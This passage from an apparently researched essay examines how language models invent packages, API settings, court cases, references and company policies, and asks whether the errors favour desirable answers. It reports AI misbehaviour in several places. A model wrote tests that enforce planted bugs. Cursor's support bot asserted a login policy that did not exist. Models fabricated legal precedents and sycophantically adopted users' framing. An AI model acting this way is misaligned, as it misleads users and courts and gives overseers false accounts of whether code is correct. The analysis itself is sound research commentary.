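Models also invent functions and settings inside real packages. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* includes an example in which a model gave CountVectorizer, scikit-learn's tool for counting words, a setting called "punctuation_pattern". No such setting exists, but CountVectorizer does have one called "token_pattern". In a Java example from *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025), a model called a nonexistent function, "setCubic", on an object that represents a polynomial. The name is what one would expect, because Java programmers conventionally start a function's name with "set" if it changes a property.

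It is harder to say how common this is. The static-analysis study reports that six models used non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of their answers, but that figure includes any answer that fails with one of four types of error, some of which come from passing the wrong kind of data to a real function. The researchers also checked 600 failures by hand and, on two of the three benchmarks, traced more than a third to vague questions or to tests that required something the question hadn't mentioned. One of their examples of a non-existent feature is "use_line_collection", a setting for drawing plots that older versions of the Matplotlib library did have, so the model was out of date rather than making something up.

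Missing information seems to matter more than anything else. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) compares calls to public libraries with calls to functions from a private project at Huawei. Four small models invented 12.75% of the first kind and 85.25% of the second. They had never seen the private code, and larger models did only slightly better. Similarly, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, had a model write configuration files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers and storage. It succeeded on 27.1% of the tasks from memory and on 62.6% when they supplied structured documentation of the available settings. (Only 59% of the benchmark's own model answers passed validation before they repaired them.)

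Most of these cases are consistent with the model reproducing what it remembers and filling gaps with whatever usually goes there. The exception is the Helm documentation in *DoGBench*, where the agent had the right information but still followed the pattern.

### Reading code by its names

Programmers also name the variables and functions in their own code, usually for what the code is meant to do. If a function called "compute_max" returns a sum, the programmer will normally call that a bug and change the code. In Searle's terms, the name works like the shopping list and the code like the contents of the belt. A model that describes the function by its name, without following the code, would be treating what the code should do as what it does.

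In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) changed only the names in programs. GPT-4o's summaries of classes (larger units of code) scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 with disguised ones. In one case it recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but without the names it could only describe the code line by line. This is weak evidence that the model trusts names too much, because the names carried real information about the code's purpose, and a human reader would also find the code harder to understand without them.

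Predicting a program's output is a better test, because the output doesn't depend on the names at all. Le and colleagues tried four kinds of renaming, including strings that are hard to tell apart (such as long rows of similar characters) and names that imply the wrong behaviour. On 96 competitive-programming solutions, the models predicted the output correctly this often:

| Model | Original names | Numbered placeholders | Look-alike strings | Terms from unrelated fields | Misleading names |
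| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Le and colleagues infer that models rely on names where they should follow the code. But if the models took the names as accurate, misleading names should have done the most damage, and here they did less than look-alike strings for every model. The result would be better explained by models losing track of which variable is which. On a second, more varied set of 37 programs, misleading names did more damage than look-alike strings for two models and less for the other two.

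Some of the drop is due to memorization. When Le and colleagues changed the inputs, GPT-4o sometimes still gave the output for the old inputs. It did so for 13 of the competitive-programming samples with the original names and only 2 with misleading ones, apparently because familiar names triggered a remembered answer.

The best evidence that models judge what code does by its names comes from *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which put names from an unrelated piece of code into the code under test. The models' answers often shifted toward what the unrelated code was about, and neither different instructions nor extra training eliminated this. The effect was smaller when the model could work out the answer from nearby code without the name. The tested models are old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and stronger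 ones may follow the code more closely.

Trusting names is a reasonable habit in ordinary code, where "compute_max" nearly always computes a maximum. The habit is based on the fact that names usually match behaviour. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model reads the name this way because a maximum would be more desirable than a sum.

### Tests that take the fault for the rule

When programmers ask a model to write tests for their code, the model often makes the opposite mistake and treats what the code does as what it should do. A test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the correct one, but often the model can infer the correct result only from the code itself.

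*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models on correct and deliberately broken code from 24 Java projects. The models either wrote the expected result for a test or judged whether a given one was right. The expected results they wrote mostly matched what the code did, including its faults. The models did up to 15.4% better when the tests had names chosen by a developer rather than generated by an automatic tool. So names can help here because they reflect what the programmer intended, which is also why they mislead in the experiments above.

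Comments work in much the same way. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) finds that good comments help models repair faulty code. Comments generated from the faulty code describe the bug as if it were intentional, and the paper finds that they are useless or slightly harmful.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults, such as a reversed comparison, in 145 past changes to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could catch. Then they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty code and asked it to write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8%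 revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct version. The rest either passed on both versions or failed on both.

In one case from SciPy, the planted bug reversed a check for a missing component, so calling the code with its default settings caused an error. Claude wrote a test that required the error, treating it as intended even though most programmers would expect and want the default settings to work.

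However, the procedure encourages this. The model runs each test on the faulty code and has up to six turns to make it pass. A test for the correct behaviour fails on that code, so the model has to rewrite it. Charoosaei and colleagues chose this design because existing test-writing tools work that way, but we can't tell from their figures what results the model would have predicted without the revisions. Konstantinou and colleagues found something similar when they asked directly for the expected results, so the revisions are probably not the only cause.

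Programmers use regression tests to find out whether a later change alters existing behaviour, so it makes sense for these tests to record what the code does now. Most code in SciPy works, so its behaviour is decent evidence of what it should do. But this inference from "is" to "ought" fails exactly when there is a bug to find. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history under study. When a developer repairs such a fault, the test will report the repair as a mistake.

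### Why wrong names say little about desirability

When a model uses the wrong name for a library that exists, desirability can't explain the error, because the programmer wants the library and doesn't care what it is called. These cases are good evidence that familiar usage and naming patterns are enough to make models state falsehoods repeatedly and without any sign of doubt.

When the package doesn't exist under any name, the three senses of "should" all apply again. In one of Churilov's examples, someone asks for a tool that draws a diagram of a database. Gemini 2.5 Pro replies that the database description first needs converting to another format, and links to a package called "@dbml/sql-to-dbml". Here too, someone else owns the prefix, so no outsider can register the name. The name fits npm's conventions, a converter would be useful, and the user has more or less asked for one. People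 ask for code because they want something done, so almost any package a model invents in reply would help if it existed.

The counting methods make this worse, because all of these studies look for names that appear in code, and code mentions only what the program uses. The counts would therefore miss unwelcome falsehoods, such as a model falsely telling a programmer that no package exists for the job or that a working function has been withdrawn. None of the studies compares invented conveniences with invented nuisances, such as a compulsory access key or a limit on file size, although real software has plenty of both.

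## Laws, court cases and references that would support the argument

A legal rule that helps one side of a lawsuit usually hurts the other, so law seems a good place to compare welcome falsehoods with unwelcome ones, which the software studies did not do. However, most of the known false authorities come from people who had asked a chatbot to help their own side, which limits the comparison.

### The law as it is and as it should be

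Lawyers call the law as it stands *lex lata* and the law as it should be *lex ferenda*. Suppose the note-taking app shuts down without warning, and the woman sues the company to get her two years of notes back. "A software company must let customers retrieve their data before it closes" might be a good rule, but it is only *lex ferenda* if no legislature has passed it and no court has applied it.

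In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets lawyers rely on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer may ask the court to adopt a new rule, but may not pretend that another court has already adopted it.

When judges face a new question, they often ask which rule would work best, and their answer can become law. The merits of a rule are therefore weak evidence that some court has adopted it, just as the usefulness of an export button is weak evidence that an app has one. But nobody can work out a case's name or starting page from the merits of a rule.

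A legal brief needs those details. In the US, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the Federal Reporter. Lawyers often add the court's holding, the legal point it decided, in brackets after the citation. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gives the example "(holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store)".

Lawyers overwhelmingly cite cases that support what they have just said. When Demir and Canbaz built a test of legal claims for *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), they had a model write the unsupported claims because real briefs would have supplied too few. Lawyers also seldom mention in a brief that they looked for a supporting case and found none. A model trained on such text will learn to predict a supporting case after almost any legal proposition.

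If the woman's lawyer asks for a case that establishes her rule, the model can take the holding from the request. It can then add two plausible parties, a court that hears such disputes, and a volume and page number. The numbers are as hard to guess as Kalai's birthday, but the rest is easy to make up. The result looks like a case that ought to exist, but the model could have built one in the same way for a bad rule.

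### Kinds of legal error

Models get the law wrong in several ways, and some of these errors are better evidence than others of a pull toward how things should be. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects examples from real court filings. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. In another filing, a lawyer cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a database number that belongs to a different case, Dolberry v. Jakob.

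A model can also invent a provision of a statute. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an "Article 15 on Data Privacy" in a law that has no such article. It distinguishes this from getting a name or number wrong, such as calling the Clean Air Act the "Air Protection Act". Mistaking what should be true for what is true can't explain a wrong name for a real law.

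A false holding is harder to catch than a made-up case, because anyone who looks up the case will find that it exists. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a defendant's lawyer wrote that the court in Blackwell v. Eskin had required plaintiffs to show the "precise defamatory content and origin" of a statement. The case is real but does not discuss the point. Another filing attributed a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" to the Supreme Court in Chambers v. NASCO. The Court did not write that sentence, though it could easily have done so, because the case does concern that power.

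Finally, a model may state a real rule that a legislature has repealed or that applies only in another jurisdiction. Because the rule is real, the most likely explanation is that the training text contains more about it than about the correct one. A desirability effect could also contribute. If it does, models should state repealed rules more often when the old rule was better than its replacement, but no legal benchmark seems to record this.

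Language models can cite real but wrong provisions far more often than invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examines 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist. The last figure may be low partly because statutes number their articles in sequence. In a code with 2,000 articles, any guess between 1 and 2,000 matches a real one, whereas a made-up pair of surnames will rarely match a real case.

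### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

In the best-known example, from 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT to find precedents. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, Shaboon v. Egyptair and Martinez v. Delta Airlines. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which contained more false citations.

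Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The phrase "existing law" comes from Rule 11. The lawyers told the court that the law already favoured their client, when they could have argued openly that it should.

All six invented cases that Charlotin names have an airline as the defendant. The lawyers needed cases like that, but anyone would expect a case about an injured passenger to be against an airline.

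Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that address AI hallucinations in filings. He normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Quarterly cases fell during the year from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

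Most of the cases involve people without lawyers, though Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Demir found that 933 of the 2,203 cases counted at the time involved false holdings, in which a real authority did not support the point it was cited for.

This database doesn't show that models tend to invent law in the user's favour, because filers choose which precedents to cite. If a chatbot invents a precedent that would hurt the filer's case, the filer is unlikely to put it in the brief. Even if a model invented helpful and harmful precedents equally often, almost all of those in the public record would be helpful.

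### How often models get the law wrong

Tests that put questions directly to models avoid the filter. An early example, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024), asked models about US federal court cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). One task gave models a citation and a year and asked for the main holding. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of those answers by hand and found only 42 without hallucinations. The task didn't ask for a holding that helped anyone, so models evidently make up law even when they aren't asked to support a side.

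Liu and colleagues also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft 92 legal documents of the kind that had got filers into trouble. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted those that matched no real case or had the wrong case name. The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, but it rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study. These rates don't include real cases cited with false holdings. In a study that Demir cites, tools that look up real documents before they answer still made mistakes on 17% to 33% of queries.

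The clearest evidence that models guess is in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), which tested three older models, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, on written exam questions. A typical question describes a trader who agreed to buy matsutake mushrooms from an apple grower, and asks whether the grower can demand payment. A law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in the 189 answers and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents were wrong.

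Kalai and colleagues' work on rare facts predicts a gap like this. Lawyers constantly quote the few main statutes, whereas most precedents appear in far fewer texts. Japanese lawyers also usually identify a precedent by its court and date, so recalling one is much like recalling a birthday. By contrast, it is not obvious why an invented precedent would be so much more desirable than an invented article of the civil code.

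Two other results fit this explanation. When Choi and colleagues added the relevant statutes to a prompt that already contained sample answers, the error rate fell for all three models, from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus. o3, which named far more authorities than the other two, produced 539 of the 676 errors. A model that names authorities more readily will name more that it hasn't learned, though o3 also had the highest error rate per mention.

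Demir tested whether language models can detect that the correct holding is missing from a list of options. He used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions that cite a case and then state its holding in brackets. The test hides the holding, and the model has to pick it from five options. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and he added "none of these" as a sixth option to every question. Six models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. When the correct holding was there, they chose "none of these" less than 8% of the time.

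In one altered question, all six models chose the same wrong holding. They seem to have assumed that the option that best fitted the passage was correct. Most of the models were small and cheap, and Demir gave them little or no room to reason, so larger ones may do better. He also tested specialised models that return a probability for each option, and several were more cautious. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered questions, but it also rejected the right one in 26% of the unaltered questions.

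Demir and Canbaz made the task easier by giving seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court along with a short claim about it. The models classified each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. On average, they marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the unaddressed ones.

Much of that difference comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. Without it, the average falls to 9.9%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, the two rates are almost equal, at 3.4% and 3.7%, but it may have had an advantage because Demir and Canbaz also used it to build the test.

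Some of the mistakes are also debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported because the description isn't in the text, but many lawyers would accept it. The models had added something that is generally true. This is a problem for anyone checking what a particular court said, but it has little to do with what the law should be.

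### Judging an answer by its warrant

An answer can cite a real law accurately and still be wrong. To catch such errors, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose judging legal answers by whether the authority gives "warrant" for the claim. They write this as a relation

W(c, a, k)

between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context and is current on that date. The authority must also have the status that the answer gives it, so a dissenting judge's opinion can't serve as binding law.

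In the paper's main example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot, "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" The chatbot could answer yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals. But a neighbouring provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking the citation alone would not reveal the error, because the rule exists, is on topic and does set a 30-day deadline.

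This example separates the senses of "should" unusually well. Thirty days fits the usual pattern and is the answer assumed in the question, but 60 days is better for the person asking. A model that wrongly answered "30" would be following the pattern or the question, and a bias toward the desirable answer would make that error less likely. However, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the pilot's 18 answers to six questions by hand to test whether their labels worked, so the pilot can't show which answer real models tend to give.

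The proposal also allows a chatbot to argue for lex ferenda, the law as it should be, if the chatbot states the current law accurately, presents the new rule as an argument and discloses authority against it. A chatbot could tell the woman's lawyer that no court has adopted her rule and then help draft the case for adopting it. Refusing to answer isn't enough, because it withholds information that the authorities support.

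Scores of this kind would show how often models present a proposal as settled law, but not whether the false law tends to be better than the real one or whom it favours. Researchers could find out by labelling each unwarranted claim on both points.

### References for scholarly claims

Models can invent scientific references much as they can invent legal precedents. A paper's title often names its subject and sometimes its main finding, so if a writer wants evidence that export buttons keep customers loyal, a model can turn that claim into a title such as "Data Portability and Customer Loyalty in Note-Taking Apps". It can then add a suitable journal and the names of researchers who work on customer loyalty. The invented title may fit the claim better than any real one, because real researchers didn't choose their titles to support this writer's claim.

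In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A web search confirmed that 8 out of a sample of 75 unconfirmed references do exist.

Familiarity also affects how often models invent references. All ten models invented more when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work, which the training text would have mentioned more often. He also cites a study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Desirability doesn't explain the difference, because good research on either condition would be welcome.

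When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, he found no references in their 3,030 answers. He infers that prompts cause models to invent references and that models have no intrinsic tendency to do so. But a model that gives no references has no chance to invent any, and its answers may contain other falsehoods. His method for detecting references was also stricter for these answers and could have missed informal ones.

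*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four large collections of scientific papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The study checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from these collections. It counted only the increase in unmatched references since chatbots became common, because formatting errors and gaps in databases had always made some references impossible to match to a real title. In August 2025, the rate of invented references was between 0.2% and 0.4% in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

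The real people named in the invented references had published 69% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references. This may reflect a drift toward the ideal reference, but it could also be because prolific researchers appear more often in the training text. In other respects, the invented references were less typical than real ones and no more impressive. They listed fewer authors, and the most experienced researcher was less often in last place, where many fields put the senior author.

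Reviewers miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85% of the invented references were still there. Naser mentions audits that found invented references in conference papers after several expert reviewers had missed them.

The evidence on government and consultancy reports consists of individual incidents. Zhao and colleagues note that invented material has turned up in government policy reports. *A major KPMG report on AI...* (Hale, 2026) describes a consultancy report on AI that contained many hallucinations. No comparable count seems to exist for either kind of report, so we don't know how common the problem is.

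### Whom the invented authorities favour

A case that helps the filer would not necessarily make the law better. The lawyer for the company that closed the note-taking app might ask a chatbot for cases holding that customers have no right to their data. If the chatbot invents one, it has given him what he asked for, but few people would call the rule desirable.

The false authorities in the Mata v. Avianca filings favored an injured plaintiff, while the false holding attributed to Blackwell v. Eskin favored a defendant by making it harder to sue. Two examples prove little, but they are what we would expect if the model's errors favor the side the user asks it to support.

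Tests in which models deal with a client or a user give better evidence for the influence of the request. *DLawBench* (2026), which has models act as lawyers in a consultation, finds that they can adopt the client's view of a dispute and invent support for it. Demir cites a study in which models were told to stop if the facts gave no basis for an argument, and most of them wrote one anyway. Outside law, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 factual questions to 14 models and found that the user's stated opinion could sway all of them.

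Models still make many errors on neutral questions, where there is no client to argue for. But Dahl and colleagues' questions, the Japanese exam and Demir's test were all designed to measure how often models are wrong, and none of the published results sort the errors by whom they favour or by whether they would improve the law. Exam questions aren't completely neutral either. Once a model has concluded that the apple grower can demand payment, it has to find a precedent that supports this, so its own conclusion has the same effect as a client's request.

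There seems to be no evidence on requests for adverse authority, meaning cases that hurt the side asking. Such requests are an ordinary part of legal work, since lawyers prepare for the other side's arguments and US professional rules require them to disclose binding authority directly against their client's position. The nearest finding is in research that Hicks describes, where even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up. A model's legal mistakes therefore don't always help the client, but conceding a point unnecessarily is different from inventing a case.

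The two lawyers in the dispute over the notes could provide the missing comparison. If a model invents a case for each of them equally often, it is following their requests. Suppose instead that it invents the case that gives customers their data back more often, regardless of who asks or which side it helps. If the opposite ruling would have been just as plausible, a desirability effect is then a serious possibility.

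## Product features and company policies that a reasonable organisation would have

The invented court cases on public record nearly always help the side that filed them. Inventions by company chatbots are more varied, and one chatbot made up a rule that the company's customers hated. Features and policies therefore make it easier to tell whether a model gave an answer because it was desirable, because it was usual, or because the asker wanted it. However, the best-known invented feature fits all three explanations.

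### The guitar tablature importer

Soundslice is a website for practising music. Its scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025), the developer Adrian Holovaty describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the scanner's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music in typed characters. After weeks of puzzlement, he tried ChatGPT himself and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played.

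Soundslice had never supported ASCII tablature or, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, advertised that it did. Holovaty considered putting up disclaimers, but the company instead built an importer, which had been near the bottom of his list of software he expected to write that year. Willison (2025) comments that this was easier than getting OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

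The false statement became true because ChatGPT repeated it to many people, and the company could see them acting on it. If ChatGPT had invented the feature for only one user, it would have left a single odd upload in the logs. Slopsquatting also depends on repetition, but there an attacker makes the invented package real.

Anyone who checks ChatGPT's claim about Soundslice today will mark it as correct. Companies are more likely to build a feature that a model invented if customers would find it convenient than if they would find it a nuisance. If companies often built such features, later counts of errors would leave out more and more of the welcome falsehoods, and a desirability effect would look smaller than it was.

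### Invented features as design advice

Some developers might see stories like this as market research. A model has learned from text about many products, so if it keeps describing a feature that one product lacks, new users may well expect that feature too. A company could ask several models how its product works and use their mistakes as a list of things newcomers will look for.

The case for changing a product to match models' mistakes seems strongest for names and layouts, where what matters most is what people would guess. If models keep sending people to Settings to export their notes, but the app's export button is under Share, moving the button to Settings would probably help even people who have never used a chatbot.

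It is less convincing for whole features. Holovaty writes that the company decided to "meet the market demand", but ChatGPT had created much of that demand by telling people to upload tablature. The number of uploads therefore partly measures how often ChatGPT gave this advice. Before that, Holovaty had given the feature a low priority. He is glad to offer a useful tool but asks, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" A better measure of demand would be the number of people who asked for the importer before ChatGPT began recommending it, or who keep using it now.

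Users also expect things they don't want. A model might equally guess that a music website charges a subscription and limits uploads, but no company should add an upload limit because a chatbot guessed that it had one.

It is hard to tell from this case why ChatGPT made the mistake. The importer would be useful, a music website could plausibly have one, and someone who has just received a page of tablature would like to hear it played.

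### A generous refund

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and the airline later refused the discount.

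The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The false rule was more generous than the real one, and a grieving customer would want to hear it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as one of an AI chatbot inventing a policy, but nothing in the ruling shows that a language model was involved. The tribunal noted that Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many support chatbots gave prewritten answers. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. That reply would fit a badly written or outdated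 script at least as well as a hallucination. The case is therefore poor evidence of what language models tend to invent, though it matters for the law of liability.

### A login rule that customers hated

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. Some wrote to customer support and received a reply from "Sam", an AI system. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam told them the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. One email, quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Cursor had no such policy. Its co-founder Michael Truell apologised and, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, blamed the episode on an AI hallucination and a bug in how the software managed sessions. Some users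 reported cancelling their subscriptions.

This rule was fairly ordinary, although a programmer with two computers would hardly call it desirable and the people who wrote to Sam had hoped for a different answer. Harrison points out in *A Lesson on the risks of AI chatbots* that products such as Microsoft Office and Netflix have similar restrictions, which customers generally dislike.

Sam also had some evidence for the rule. Users had just reported the logouts, and a one-device limit would cause them. But Sam wrongly assumed that the software was behaving as its makers intended. Models make much the same mistake when they write tests that enforce a bug.

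The rule was bad for customers, but the email described a product that worked as designed, which sounds better for the company than a product with a bug. Someone determined to find an ideal behind the error could therefore find one. A study of the desirability effect would have to decide who a statement must be good for before looking at the model's errors, because otherwise almost any falsehood would count as evidence for the effect.

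### Permission to break the law

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages. The Markup, a news organisation, tested the chatbot for *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, an investigation first published in March 2024. The chatbot wrongly answered that landlords didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, that restaurants could refuse cash and that employers could take their workers' tips. It also wrongly suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices. One reporter once got the right answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one.

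These answers would suit many owners, but few people would say that employers ought to take their workers' tips. The errors are therefore evidence against a general tendency to state what should be true, and they fit better with a tendency to agree with the request. But the chatbot answered no when The Markup asked, "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?" If it was agreeing with anything, it was with what a landlord would presumably like to hear.

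Some of these errors could also have arisen because the chatbot gave the usual American answer where New York's law is unusual. In most of the US, a shop may refuse cash, and in many states landlords may turn away tenants with vouchers. This explanation wouldn't cover its answers about tips and funeral prices, because both are subject to federal rules.

The chatbot may also have found no page about a rule and concluded that no rule existed. It stated, for example, that "there are no regulations in New York City" requiring businesses to accept cash. Such a mistake favours owners only because owners ask about restrictions. Questions from the people those restrictions protect would help to separate the explanations. A tenant who asks "Can my landlord refuse my voucher?" hopes to hear "no", so a chatbot that tells people what they hope to hear should get this question right more often than the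 landlord's version.

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city kept the chatbot online. THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot's page now warned people not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. Nearly two years later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When the auditors asked about business rubbish collection, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. City officials put its accuracy above 95%, but the auditors counted all the questions people had asked and calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the new mayor called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February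 2026.

Another government chatbot made a mistake that seems to come almost entirely from assuming the usual pattern holds. Alaska's court system spent about a year building an assistant for people dealing with a dead person's estate. NACM's *Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) dates its release to January, and *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (Perlo, 2026) describes the problems along the way. The AI Incident Database records that, during development, the team asked the chatbot where to get legal help and it recommended the alumni network of a law school in Alaska. Alaska is the only US state without a law school, so the same guess would have been right in the other 49. The developers had meant the chatbot to use only the information they gave it.

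### Why answering is easier than disputing

If an app can't export notes, the question "How do I export my notes?" contains a false premise, but the text a language model learns from strongly favours an answer that accepts it. In manuals and forums, instructions usually follow a "how do I" question, because people write instructions for features that exist, and those who don't know whether a feature exists often don't reply. Once the model has written "Open Settings", the most likely continuation names a menu and a button.

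To dispute the question, the model would have to notice the assumption, have a reason to doubt it, and then tell the user something they didn't ask about. A reason for doubt is especially hard to find with small products. Manuals rarely list the features an app lacks, so the fact that a model has never encountered an export button in an obscure app is only weak evidence that the app lacks one.

A model that challenged every uncertain premise would also get many ordinary questions wrong, because most people who ask how to use a feature are asking about one that exists. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that checking premises poorly makes models worse at general question answering.

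*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests how much the wording matters. It gives Minerva-7B, a small language model, falsehoods that contradict 25 facts, each worded in five ways. The model got 18 of the facts wrong when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but only 3 when the prompt stated it as a premise. For 16 facts, the model failed only on the presupposed version, and for one, it failed only on the premise version. In most of these cases the model evidently had the right information, so it wasn't just guessing about things it had never learned. But the test covered only one model, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

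A request for a feature can be enough to make a model assume it exists, even when that feature is neither sensible nor usual. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents that operate software, includes a task in which an agent had to sort a product catalogue by a field called "Heavy shoulder". The catalogue had no such field, and it is hard to imagine why any would. The agent planned to look for the column header, then clicked on an unrelated element, noting that it was "assuming" this was the right one.

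### How often models accept a false premise

Even models of similar size differ widely in how often they invent answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions, such as requests for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model invented an answer 69.1% of the time, compared with about 26%, 13% and 7% for three comparable small models. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it often failed to recognise when it shouldn't answer.

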